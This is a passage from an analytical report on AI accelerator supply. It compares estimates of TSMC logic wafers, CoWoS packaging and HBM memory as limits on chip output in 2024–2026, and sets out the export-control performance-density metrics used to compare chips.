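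Morgan Stanley also forecast the value of the wafers, so its price per wafer can be checked against Epoch AI's. It forecast $5.84 billion for the B200's wafers, or about $26,500 each. This is about 50% more than Epoch AI's median for 5 nm wafers, and far above its highest price for the 4 nm versions, $20,000. For all AI processors, Morgan Stanley forecast $14.57 billion, an average of about $21,200 per wafer. Only the B200's price looks inconsistent with Epoch AI's, since the average without it is about $18,700, which is within Epoch AI's range.

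The dollar figure for the B200 may include some packaging, or Morgan Stanley may have expected Nvidia to pay a premium. The wafer count may also be too low for the revenue. At $18,700 a wafer, $5.84 billion would buy about 312,000 wafers, enough for 4.4 million B200s at the lower yield and 7.0 million at the higher one. An estimate based on Morgan Stanley's dollar figure can therefore be about 40 percent higher than one based on its wafer count.

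Morgan Stanley's forecast that Nvidia would use 535,000 wafers in 2025 is nearly double the 283,000 that Epoch AI later calculated from Nvidia's sales and inventory. If Nvidia used 535,000 wafers to make the chips that Epoch AI counts, each wafer must have yielded only about half as many good dies as Epoch AI assumes. For the B200, that would mean a die yield of around 32 percent, below the 40 percent in Epoch AI's pessimistic case. The forecast was more likely too high, although some of the gap could be wafers that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. The two sources give similar figures for Nvidia's share of AI wafers. Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would use 77 percent of all AI wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it used 74 percent of the four designers' total.

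### Wafers and lithography machines per gigawatt

AI companies often describe their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power instead of numbers of chips. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel converts gigawatts into wafers in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview. He estimates that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity using Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

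Patel then works out how many lithography machines it takes to make those wafers. The finest layers of an advanced chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV, so the 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million passes through an EUV machine. The 5 nm and memory wafers need far fewer passes each, but there are enough of them to bring the total to about 2 million.

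An EUV machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90 percent of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. Two million passes would take 3.4 machines a year, which Patel rounds up to three and a half. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs around $50 billion.

To get a ceiling for the whole industry, Patel adds up the machines. Chipmakers already have about 250 to 300. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects it to be making little more than 100 a year by 2030, because its suppliers of light sources and lenses cannot expand quickly. That gives about 700 machines by the end of the decade:

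> 700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts a year

The ceiling assumes that every EUV machine in the world is used for AI chips, which Patel says will not happen, since some are needed for phone and PC chips. He also applies a fixed rate of 75 wafers an hour to old and new machines alike. ASML has improved its machines' throughput considerably over the years, so the ceiling could be too low. The number of wafers needed per gigawatt will also change after Rubin. Patel uses the ceiling mainly to judge whether companies' plans are physically possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which is about a quarter of the ceiling.

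Patel's estimate covers a whole system, so dividing the area of 55,000 wafers by the area of a Rubin die would give too many accelerators. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) list the other chips in a Rubin system that use 3 nm wafers: its Vera central processors, the switches that connect the accelerators, and the signal processors in its optical links. They also calculate that TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators or 1.5 million more TPU v7s from about 109,000 wafers reserved for smartphones.

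This works out at only about six Rubin accelerators, or thirteen large dies, per wafer. Even the low estimate for an H100-sized die, 25 per wafer, would give twelve accelerators with two dies each. Much of the difference may come from the other chips in the system, and some may come from yields on the newer process. If Patel's gigawatt uses wafers at the same rate, it contains about 350,000 Rubins, with roughly 2.9 kilowatts for each one and its share of the surrounding equipment. Dean had projected about 3.3 kilowatts, so the two SemiAnalysis figures seem reasonable together. They also show that an estimator needs to know whether a figure for "AI wafers" in 2026 includes processors and networking before converting it into accelerators.

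### The shortage of 2026

In April 2025 Dean wrote that wafer production was "very unlikely to bottleneck AI chip production over the next three years". Dean started from accelerators' 3 percent share in 2023. TSMC's N5 and N3 lines had also reportedly run at as little as 70 percent of capacity at times. Dean calculated that even if accelerator production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of existing capacity by 2027, and TSMC was adding about 15 percent a year. Dean expected wafers to slow the growth in chip production only after 2027.

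The shortage came in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues described N3 wafers as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing, if not the biggest, and estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of N3 output that year and 86 percent in 2027. These shares include central processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. Chiam and colleagues also expected TSMC to run its N3 lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some steps to other factories. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm capacity was still short.

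Dean's calculation treated N5 and N3 wafers as a single pool, but accelerators did not use the two processes evenly. In 2025 most of Nvidia's wafers were still N5, while N3 mainly served phones and PCs. In 2026 Nvidia began moving to N3 with Rubin, Amazon did so with Trainium3, and Google greatly increased production of its N3 TPUs. Dean knew that Rubin would probably use N3, but a combined calculation could not show how scarce N3 wafers would become, and spare N5 wafers could not relieve a shortage of N3.

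Phone and processor makers had ordered the 40 percent of N3 wafers that did not go to accelerators, so those wafers were not spare. TSMC had also been slow to expand. According to Chiam and colleagues, its capital spending did not exceed its earlier peak until 2025, well into the AI boom. Patel says that when Google asked for more wafers, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps provide another 5 to 10 percent for 2026. He describes this account as his own reconstruction from supply-chain data.

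According to Korean and Taiwanese press, TSMC was on course to raise its 3 nm capacity from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily, TSMC will make about 1.8 million 3 nm wafers in 2026. Sixty percent of that is about 1.1 million, nearly three times what Epoch AI attributes to accelerators on both nodes in 2025, though the 2026 figure includes the other AI chips. By Patel's ratio, 1.1 million wafers would be enough for about 20 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

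TSMC's latest results show that demand has moved to N3, its 3 nm process. In the second quarter of 2026, 5 nm brought in 33 percent of wafer revenue and 3 nm brought in 30 percent. In the third quarter, 3 nm rose to 33 percent while 5 nm fell to 28 percent, and total revenue reached $46.7 billion, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call. In the third quarter of 2025, the 3 nm share was 23 percent and total revenue was $33.1 billion (TSMC, 2025).

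These results also show a weakness in the revenue method. If wafers still bring in about 85 percent of TSMC's revenue, 3 nm wafers earned about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2025 price of $20,000 each, that would be about 655,000 wafers, or 218,000 a month. But TSMC was not due to reach even 180,000 a month until the end of the year, and at that capacity the average price would have to be at least $24,000 to produce the same revenue. Part of the gap could be explained if TSMC ran its lines above nominal capacity, or if packaging revenue grew faster and reduced the wafer share below 85 percent. Still, an analyst who keeps using the 2025 price will probably overestimate the number of 3 nm wafers in 2026 by at least a fifth.

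TSMC is now expanding N3, although it normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the October call that a new factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and one in Japan in 2028. He also announced another in Tainan for the first half of 2028. Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*, attributes that decision to strong customer demand. None of these factories will add to supply in 2026. In the meantime, as Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) also reports, TSMC is converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which adds N3 wafers but reduces the supply of N5 wafers.

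According to the press reports, 3 nm capacity is expected to reach 210,000 wafers a month by mid-2027, which may not be enough to meet demand. Wei said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Chiam and colleagues expected in March that TSMC would not be able to meet demand fully for two years, mainly because it lacked the cleanroom space to install more machines.

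Until the new factories open, AI companies can get many more N3 wafers only if other customers give theirs up. Phone makers are the most likely to do so, because some are moving to TSMC's newer 2 nm node and higher memory prices are making phones more expensive, which reduces demand. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Giving 5 percent of those to AI would let TSMC make about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPU v7s, if their designers could also get the memory and packaging.

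## When packaging or memory sets the limit

Logic wafer supply sets only an upper limit on the number of accelerators, because every accelerator also needs packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four US designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value, but only 10 percent of advanced logic wafers. Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory probably was by the end of 2025. In 2026 both are still in short supply, and so are N3 wafers.

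### The smallest of three numbers

The number of accelerators that the industry can make is the smallest of the numbers that logic, packaging and memory each allow:

> units = packaging yield × min(working dies ÷ dies per package, CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer, HBM supply ÷ HBM per package)

HBM can be measured in stacks, gigabytes or dollars, as long as supply and use are in the same unit. Packaging yield applies equally to all three terms, so it doesn't affect which is smallest.

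Suppose the whole industry had made only H200s in the last quarter of 2024. TSMC produced about 453,000 N5-family wafers that quarter, enough for 18 million H200s at 40 working dies per wafer. But it could process only about 105,000 CoWoS wafers, enough for 2.8 million H200s at 27 packages per wafer. That is less than a sixth of the number the logic wafers allowed. The HBM sold that quarter was worth about $7.5 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, an H200's 141 gigabytes cost $2,115, so there was enough memory for 3.5 million H200s.

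The table repeats the calculation for the last quarter of 2025, with the whole industry making B300s. It leaves out packaging losses.

| Millions of accelerators allowed by | Q4 2024, all H200s | Q4 2025, all B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (N5 family) | 18.1 | 11.5 |
| Packaging | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Memory | 3.5 | 2.6 |

TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity between the two quarters, but a B300 takes up about twice as much of a CoWoS wafer as an H200, so the number of packages stayed the same. Memory became the limit because each B300 uses 288 gigabytes.

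The $15 price per gigabyte of memory is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, and subtracting the cost of the logic die, packaging and auxiliary parts leaves roughly $13 to $17 a gigabyte for memory. If memory cost less than about $14 a gigabyte, packaging would set the limit in both quarters. Logic would not set the limit at any plausible memory price. Phone and PC makers had ordered most of those N5 wafers, but even a fifth of them would have been enough for more H200s than TSMC could package.

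Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in the SemiAnalysis article *AI Capacity Constraints* that Nvidia had ordered H100 wafers well before TSMC could package them. TSMC held the almost fully processed wafers in a "die bank" and could not book the revenue until it finished them. A wafer count based on TSMC's revenue leaves out such wafers until then, while a count based on wafers started would count them as accelerators too early.

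Patel and colleagues explain that weak sales of phones, PCs and ordinary servers had left spare logic capacity on N5 lines, whereas AI already accounted for most demand for CoWoS and HBM. Accelerator designers could also get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, which is why Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025. But they had to wait for new capacity to get much more packaging or memory.

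### How many packages fit on a CoWoS wafer

Each package needs an interposer large enough to hold its logic dies and memory stacks. Epoch AI estimates the interposer's size from the total area of these parts, allowing 11 by 11 mm for each HBM stack. It then calculates how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer.

An H200 has one logic die of 814 square millimetres and six HBM stacks of 121 each, for a total of 1,540. The standard formula for gross dies, with 3 mm of edge loss, gives 27 H200s per wafer, which matches the figure in Morgan Stanley's *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the same calculation for other chips, using Morgan Stanley's die sizes.

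| Chip | Logic area (mm²) | HBM stacks | Total area (mm²) | Packages per wafer, by formula | Packages per wafer, Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 814 | 6 | 1,540 | 27 | 27 |
| TPU v7 | 1,400 | 8 | 2,368 | 15 | 16 |
| B300 | 1,700 | 8 | 2,668 | 13 | 14 |
| Trainium3 | 1,400 | 4 | 1,884 | 21 | 17 |
| Rubin | 1,700 | 8 | 2,668 | 13 | 8 |

The formula works well for the H200, TPU v7 and B300, but badly for Rubin. Eight packages per wafer would imply an interposer of about 3,600 square millimetres, a third more than Rubin's main dies and memory need. Smaller input/output dies, gaps between components and larger HBM4 stacks may take up the rest. An analyst who knows only the size of the compute dies could therefore considerably overestimate Rubin output.

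By Morgan Stanley's figures, TSMC needs 37 CoWoS wafers to package 1,000 H200s, 71 for 1,000 B300s and 125 for 1,000 Rubins. As with dies, the number of packages per wafer falls faster than package area rises. H200 packages cover about 59 percent of a wafer, while B300 packages cover about 53 percent.

About five of TSMC's current 5.5-field packages fit on a wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC plans packages of 9.5 fields in 2027 and 14 in 2028. A square 14-field package would be about 110 mm wide, so fewer than four would fit on a wafer. Designers sometimes choose smaller packages, however. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese press report that links Nvidia's decision against a four-die package for Rubin Ultra to mounting constraints in advanced packaging.

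### Estimating the supply of packaging and memory

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI uses outside reports of monthly capacity at the end of each year:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

It assumes that capacity grew linearly between these dates and adds up the monthly figures. The midpoints of the ranges give an average capacity of about 54,000 wafers a month in 2025, or 645,000 for the year. This total depends on the capacity assumed at each date. Chan and colleagues estimate that TSMC could process 32,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, which would lower the 2025 total to about 612,000 and raise the four designers' share from 87 to 92 percent. Quarterly figures are less certain, since TSMC may have installed its new machines in bursts.

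Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because the best public figures are in dollars. Micron valued the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To split the annual totals into quarters, Epoch AI divides one maker's quarterly HBM revenue by its estimated market share. For example, Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. If Micron had a fifth of the market, the whole market was worth nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter is $9.5 billion.

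Epoch AI then converts each designer's chips into dollars of memory:

> HBM used ($) = units × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Any error in the price causes a proportional error in the share. If Epoch AI's prices were 10 percent too high, the four designers' true share of HBM in 2025 would be about 82 percent, not 90. Dollar totals also rise when memory makers raise prices, so an analyst cannot treat dollar growth in the HBM market as growth in the amount of memory.

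### Shares of supply in 2024 and 2025

Nvidia uses more of every input than AMD, Google and Amazon combined, and its share of the four designers' memory use rose the most.

| Input | Four designers, 2025 | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 5.4% | 7.4% |
| CoWoS | 87% | 53.4% | 58.5% |
| HBM (by value) | 90% | 45.6% | 69.3% |

Nvidia's HBM spending nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the market doubled. Nvidia's newer chips have far more memory, and in December 2024 the US restricted HBM exports to China, which left more for American designers. Memory made up 60 percent of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on components in 2025.

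Another version of the 2025 result from Epoch AI puts the shares at over 90 percent for both CoWoS and HBM, and about 12 percent for logic. It uses lower supply figures, 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers and 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers, because it matches the year's chips with earlier production. For example, it assumes that a logic wafer is finished 16 weeks before the accelerator ships, instead of 10. The choice of time window moves the shares by a few percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between logic and the other two inputs.

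The shares changed during the year, which the annual figures don't show. The four designers took 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 percent for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64–68 percent during 2024 to about 85 percent in early 2025 and 97 percent in the last quarter of 2025.

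The 97 percent figure depends heavily on how Epoch AI treats inventory. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80 percent of this was for GPUs, that HBM made up about half of the GPU portion, and that Nvidia bought 70 percent of that HBM in the fourth quarter. On those assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of memory to its stocks that quarter, or 9 percent of world supply. Without that addition, the four designers' share would have been about 88 percent, not far above their 84 percent share of CoWoS. Still, Nvidia probably wouldn't have stockpiled so much memory if it had been easy to get.

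### How the estimates compare with the banks'

Several analysts publish the number of CoWoS wafers each designer used, so it is the easiest figure to compare. The table shows it in thousands of wafers. The banks list Google's chips under Broadcom.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187 | 192 | 200 |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 377 | – | 425 |
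| AMD, 2024 | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55 | 52 | 60 |
| Google, 2024 | 51 | 70 | 68 |
| Google, 2025 | 81 | 96 | 85 |

The estimates for Nvidia are close, especially after excluding the 35,000 wafers packaged outside TSMC from Morgan Stanley's 425,000 for 2025. The remaining 390,000 are 3 percent above Epoch AI's figure. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, had forecast that Nvidia would need 380,000 wafers of CoWoS-L, the version of CoWoS that Blackwell uses.

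For Google in 2024, both banks' figures are at least a third higher than Epoch AI's. Broadcom also makes chips for other customers, including Meta, which may explain part of the difference. But Global Semi Research put Google's use in 2025 at about 80,000 wafers, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure.

The Nvidia comparison is the best of these checks because Epoch AI and Morgan Stanley use methods that could easily have given different answers. Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from Nvidia's revenue and divides by packages per wafer, while Morgan Stanley's analysts question suppliers in Asia. The methods are not fully independent, since Epoch AI also uses bank research and everyone reads the same trade press. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell how independent its estimates are of the others.

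Agreement on percentages is weaker evidence. Epoch AI takes most of its capacity figures from SemiWiki, an industry website, and cites SemiWiki's shares for Google (13 percent) and AMD (8 percent) to support its own. SemiMedia (2025) published the same shares in January 2025, along with the same capacity ranges for the end of 2025 and 2026. The shares were therefore forecasts for the year rather than measurements, and probably came from the same research as the capacity figures. None of the comparisons tests TSMC's total capacity. If it was 10 percent higher than the trade press reported, every designer's estimated share would be too high, however well the wafer counts agreed.

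TrendForce's estimates provide a similar check for memory. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM by value in 2025 at 68 percent, AMD's at 10, Google's at 9 and Amazon's at 8. Epoch AI's estimates are 69, 7, 8 and 6 percent, respectively. This leaves 5 percent for everyone else in TrendForce's estimates and 10 percent in Epoch AI's.

### Supply that no designer accounts for

Epoch AI uses "Other" for supply that it cannot assign to the four designers. This category combines chips from other designers, idle capacity, suppliers' inventory, and any errors in the estimates. In 2025 it made up about 13 percent of CoWoS supply, or 84,000 wafers. Chan and colleagues list about 46,000 wafers that year for smaller customers such as Marvell and AMD's Xilinx division, so perhaps half of "Other" was real demand. The rest may have been idle capacity or an overestimate of supply.

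A large change in the remainder can reveal a buyer that the estimates don't track. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign about 36 percent of HBM, worth $2.65 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before the US restrictions took effect. If they were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or half to two-thirds of the remainder. In the next quarter the remainder fell to $940 million. (Huawei's memory supply is the subject of a later section.)

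A small remainder is harder to interpret. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with different assumptions, and for 2025 as a whole, the four designers' use of HBM exceeds the world's supply in about 5 percent of the runs. For CoWoS this almost never happens. In the first quarter, however, a substantial number of runs have the designers using more CoWoS than TSMC could provide, which is impossible. The 99 percent estimate for that quarter is therefore good evidence that packaging was very tight, but not that exactly 1 percent of capacity was free.

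The remainder also leaves out packaging at other companies, because Epoch AI counts only TSMC's capacity. According to Chan and colleagues, Amkor, ASE and others raised their combined capacity from 6,000 to 23,000 wafers a month during 2025. Including this capacity would reduce the four designers' share of packaging from 87 percent to a little under 70 percent. But Nvidia used these companies for the older CoWoS-S and the cheaper CoWoS-R, so they did little to relieve the shortage of CoWoS-L for Blackwell.

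### Capacity and shortages in 2026

Epoch AI's forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 now looks too low. In May 2026, Chan and colleagues expected 120,000 at TSMC and 50,000 elsewhere. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce range of 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC alone. Assuming that TSMC ends the year at 130,000 a month instead of 100,000 raises its estimated 2026 total from about 1.0 million wafers to 1.2 million. Chan and colleagues expect 165,000 a month by the end of 2027. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of a higher figure.

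Analysts disagree about whether this expansion has ended the packaging shortage. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called CoWoS "tight but easing" and considered N3 wafers the main limit. TechSoda reports that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand should narrow from 20 percent early in the year to 10 percent at the end, and argues that memory is now the limit. But on a call in July, TSMC's C. C. Wei said that CoWoS was still "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen reports that it was still short in September, and TSMC has since reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

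Morgan Stanley's figures fit the view that packaging is still tight. Interpolating between its year-end capacities implies that customers used about 88 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and will use about 94 percent in 2026. According to Chiam and colleagues, packaging and N3 wafers can be scarce at the same time because TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging would be useless without them. When TSMC plans this way, the terms in the formula are close to one another, so a small error in any of them can change which is smallest.

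Estimates of AI's share of N3 output in 2026 also vary. TrendForce puts it at 36 percent, up from 5 percent in 2025, while SemiAnalysis puts it at just under 60 percent. SemiAnalysis includes central processors and networking chips, which probably explains much of the gap. Chan and colleagues' wafer counts for accelerators alone add up to about 545,000, or 30 percent of the roughly 1.8 million N3 wafers that TSMC can make in 2026.

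Packaging figures alone can still give much too high a count. Chan and colleagues multiply Nvidia's CoWoS allocations by packages per wafer and get 5.5 million B300s, 2.1 million Rubins and 2.0 million H200s in 2026, a total of 9.6 million. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million for Nvidia. TSMC will package some chips too late for Nvidia to sell them in 2026, but an eight-week delay cannot explain a gap of 3.7 million. Nvidia may not use all the capacity it has booked, or it may lack the memory for that many accelerators.

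Memory supply will probably take the longest to catch up with demand. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*) and has sold its output through 2029 (Schoon, 2026, *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*). A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Ordinary memory has also become about as profitable as HBM, so manufacturers have less reason to switch production to HBM unless accelerator designers pay more.

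Packaging is easier to expand. Chen's July report puts the wait for new equipment at seven to nine months, and designers can also turn to Amkor, ASE or Intel's competing process, EMIB. TSMC's next N3 factory will not start volume production until 2027. An estimate for 2027 should therefore begin with memory and N3 wafers, and use packaging capacity mainly to check that TSMC and its competitors could assemble that many accelerators.

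## Performance per unit of silicon area

Wafer, packaging and memory supply determine how much logic silicon goes into accelerators. To convert that silicon into computing capacity, an analyst multiplies its area by its performance density, which is 19.4 for the H100. For Rubin, it is about 39 with 16-bit numbers and about 86 with 8-bit numbers, so the choice of number format can more than double the estimated capacity of the same wafers.

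### The export-control definition

Analysts borrow their definitions from US export controls. The formulas are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports:

> TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
>
> performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

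MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This counts as two operations on datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the chip's advertised speed. The bit length is that of the longer number in the multiplication. Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by bit length gives most chips a similar score in every number format.

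The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts its speed at 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that speed by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832 for both chips, and dividing the TPP by the die's area gives the density of 19.4.

The exporter must use the chip's highest TPP across number formats, based on its speed for dense calculations, in which the chip processes every number, including zeros. The applicable die area is the total area of all logic dies made on a process with non-planar transistors, such as the fin-shaped ones that TSMC has used since its 16 nm generation. It includes separate input/output (I/O) dies made on such a process but excludes memory dies and passive interposers.

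The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if the density is 5.92 or more. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A milder category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on an H100-sized die, which gives it a density of 2.9, so it narrowly misses both tests for the milder category.

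An April 2026 amendment in the Federal Register changed only a date in a note to this entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly changed other parts of the chip rules, namely those on remote use of data centres, the countries that need licences, and the checks chip factories must make.

### Number formats and sparse ratings

The table compares dense speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of operations per second. It uses twice the H100's logic area, or 1,628 square millimetres, for each two-die chip. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts Rubin's two dies at around 800 square millimetres each, and Blackwell's are about the same size.

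| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Highest TPP | Highest TPP per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 15,800 | 19 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 40,000 | 25 |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 54,000 | 33 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 140,000 | 86 |

The B300 looks slightly slower than the B200 at 16 and 8 bits only because the table gives the B300's speed in an eight-chip server and the B200's in a 72-chip rack. Nvidia rates both chips about a tenth higher in the rack.

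For the H100 and B200, TPP is the same in every format they support. The B300 differs because Nvidia made it faster at 4 bits but not at 8 or 16. Rubin's speed more than quadruples from 16 bits to 8, rather than doubling as is normal. A Rubin is therefore equivalent to about 4.0 H100s at 16 bits and 8.8 at 8 bits.

Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speed in its chip sales data because AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models, but it used TPP to compare Huawei with Nvidia. A million B300s equal 2.3 million H100e by 8-bit speed and 3.4 million by highest TPP, so for the same shipments, an estimate based on TPP could be about 50% higher than one based on 8-bit speed.

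A chip's performance can differ greatly even between two 8-bit formats. *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* (Kampman, 2026) lists Rubin at 17.5 PFLOPS for FP8, which uses floating-point numbers, but only 0.25 for INT8, which uses integers. A Rubin would count as an eighth of an H100 if the two were compared by INT8 speed. An analyst should use FP8 for Rubin, although INT8 is the only 8-bit option for older chips such as the A100.

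Sparse ratings are another source of error. They apply when a regular pattern of zeros lets the chip skip part of the work, and they are usually twice the dense ratings. Rubin is an exception, with 4-bit speeds of 50 PFLOPS sparse and 35 dense on Nvidia's product page. HWCooling had earlier reported a dense speed of 25, half the sparse one, and an analyst who still uses that number will underestimate the chip's dense 4-bit speed by 29 percent. Nvidia's technical overview labels the 50 as "Transformer Engine compute" without calling it sparse, and an analyst who treats it as dense will overestimate that speed by 43 percent.

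### Which silicon to include

The H100 and B200 have their I/O circuits on the main dies. According to Epoch AI, Rubin has them on separate chiplets (small dies), which leaves more of the main dies for arithmetic. Nvidia counts 12 chips in a Rubin package. Eight are memory stacks and two are compute dies, so the other two are presumably for I/O. Leaving out their area overstates Rubin's density relative to older chips. If including it raised Rubin's logic area to 2.4 times the H100's, Rubin's density would be 72 instead of 86.

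Whether to include the I/O dies depends on the purpose of the estimate. An analyst estimating how many Rubins TSMC can make from its N3 wafers should count only the dies made on N3, while one comparing how efficiently two chips use silicon should count all the logic.

Including memory in the area would change the result far more. A B300 has 96 memory dies. If each covers about 121 square millimetres, the area Epoch AI allows for a memory stack, they total about 11,600 square millimetres, seven times the logic area. The B300's density would then fall from 33 to about 4. Memory dies come from different factories, so this figure would not help convert logic wafers into capacity.

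### Performance per chip, per watt and per dollar

A chip's speed advantage over another can be much larger than its advantage per unit of area. At 4 bits, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but the Ascend's two dies measure only about 400 square millimetres each, so the B300 is about 3.3 times as fast per unit of area. If the B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend costs the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar, and the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

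Density can also improve faster than energy efficiency. In Dean's AI 2027 forecast, density rises 3.6-fold between 2023 and 2027, while the data-centre power needed per H100e falls from 1.3 to 0.55 kilowatts, a 2.4-fold improvement. The power needed for each H100-sized piece of silicon therefore rises by about half, from 0.86 to 1.3 kilowatts, so a power company that planned only for growth in silicon area would build too little capacity.

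Dean also expects the total cost of owning an H100e to fall from $50,000 to $15,000. Multiplying each year's cost by that year's density gives $30,000 to $36,000 per H100-sized piece of silicon throughout the period. In the forecast, computing therefore gets cheaper because each piece of silicon does more, while the silicon and everything around it cost about the same.

Nvidia's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre allow a rough check of Dean's forecast of 0.55 kilowatts per H100e in 2027. With Nvidia's power-management system, the site can hold 40,000 Rubins, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin. That is 0.28 kilowatts per H100e by 8-bit speed and 0.62 by 16-bit speed. Dean's forecast therefore looks far too pessimistic by 8-bit speed and slightly optimistic by 16-bit speed.

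### Splitting growth into area and density

A new chip's gain in performance is its gain in area multiplied by its gain in density:

> performance ratio = area ratio × density ratio

The B200 has 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit performance, mostly because it uses twice the silicon area. Its performance per unit of area is 1.25 times the H100's. Dean expected Rubin to have six times the H100's 16-bit performance on 2.4 times the area, or 2.5 times the performance per unit of area.

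| Chip, compared with the H100 | Performance | Area | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Rubin as forecast, 16-bit | 6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Rubin as published, 16-bit | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rubin as published, 8-bit | 8.8 | 2 | 4.4 |

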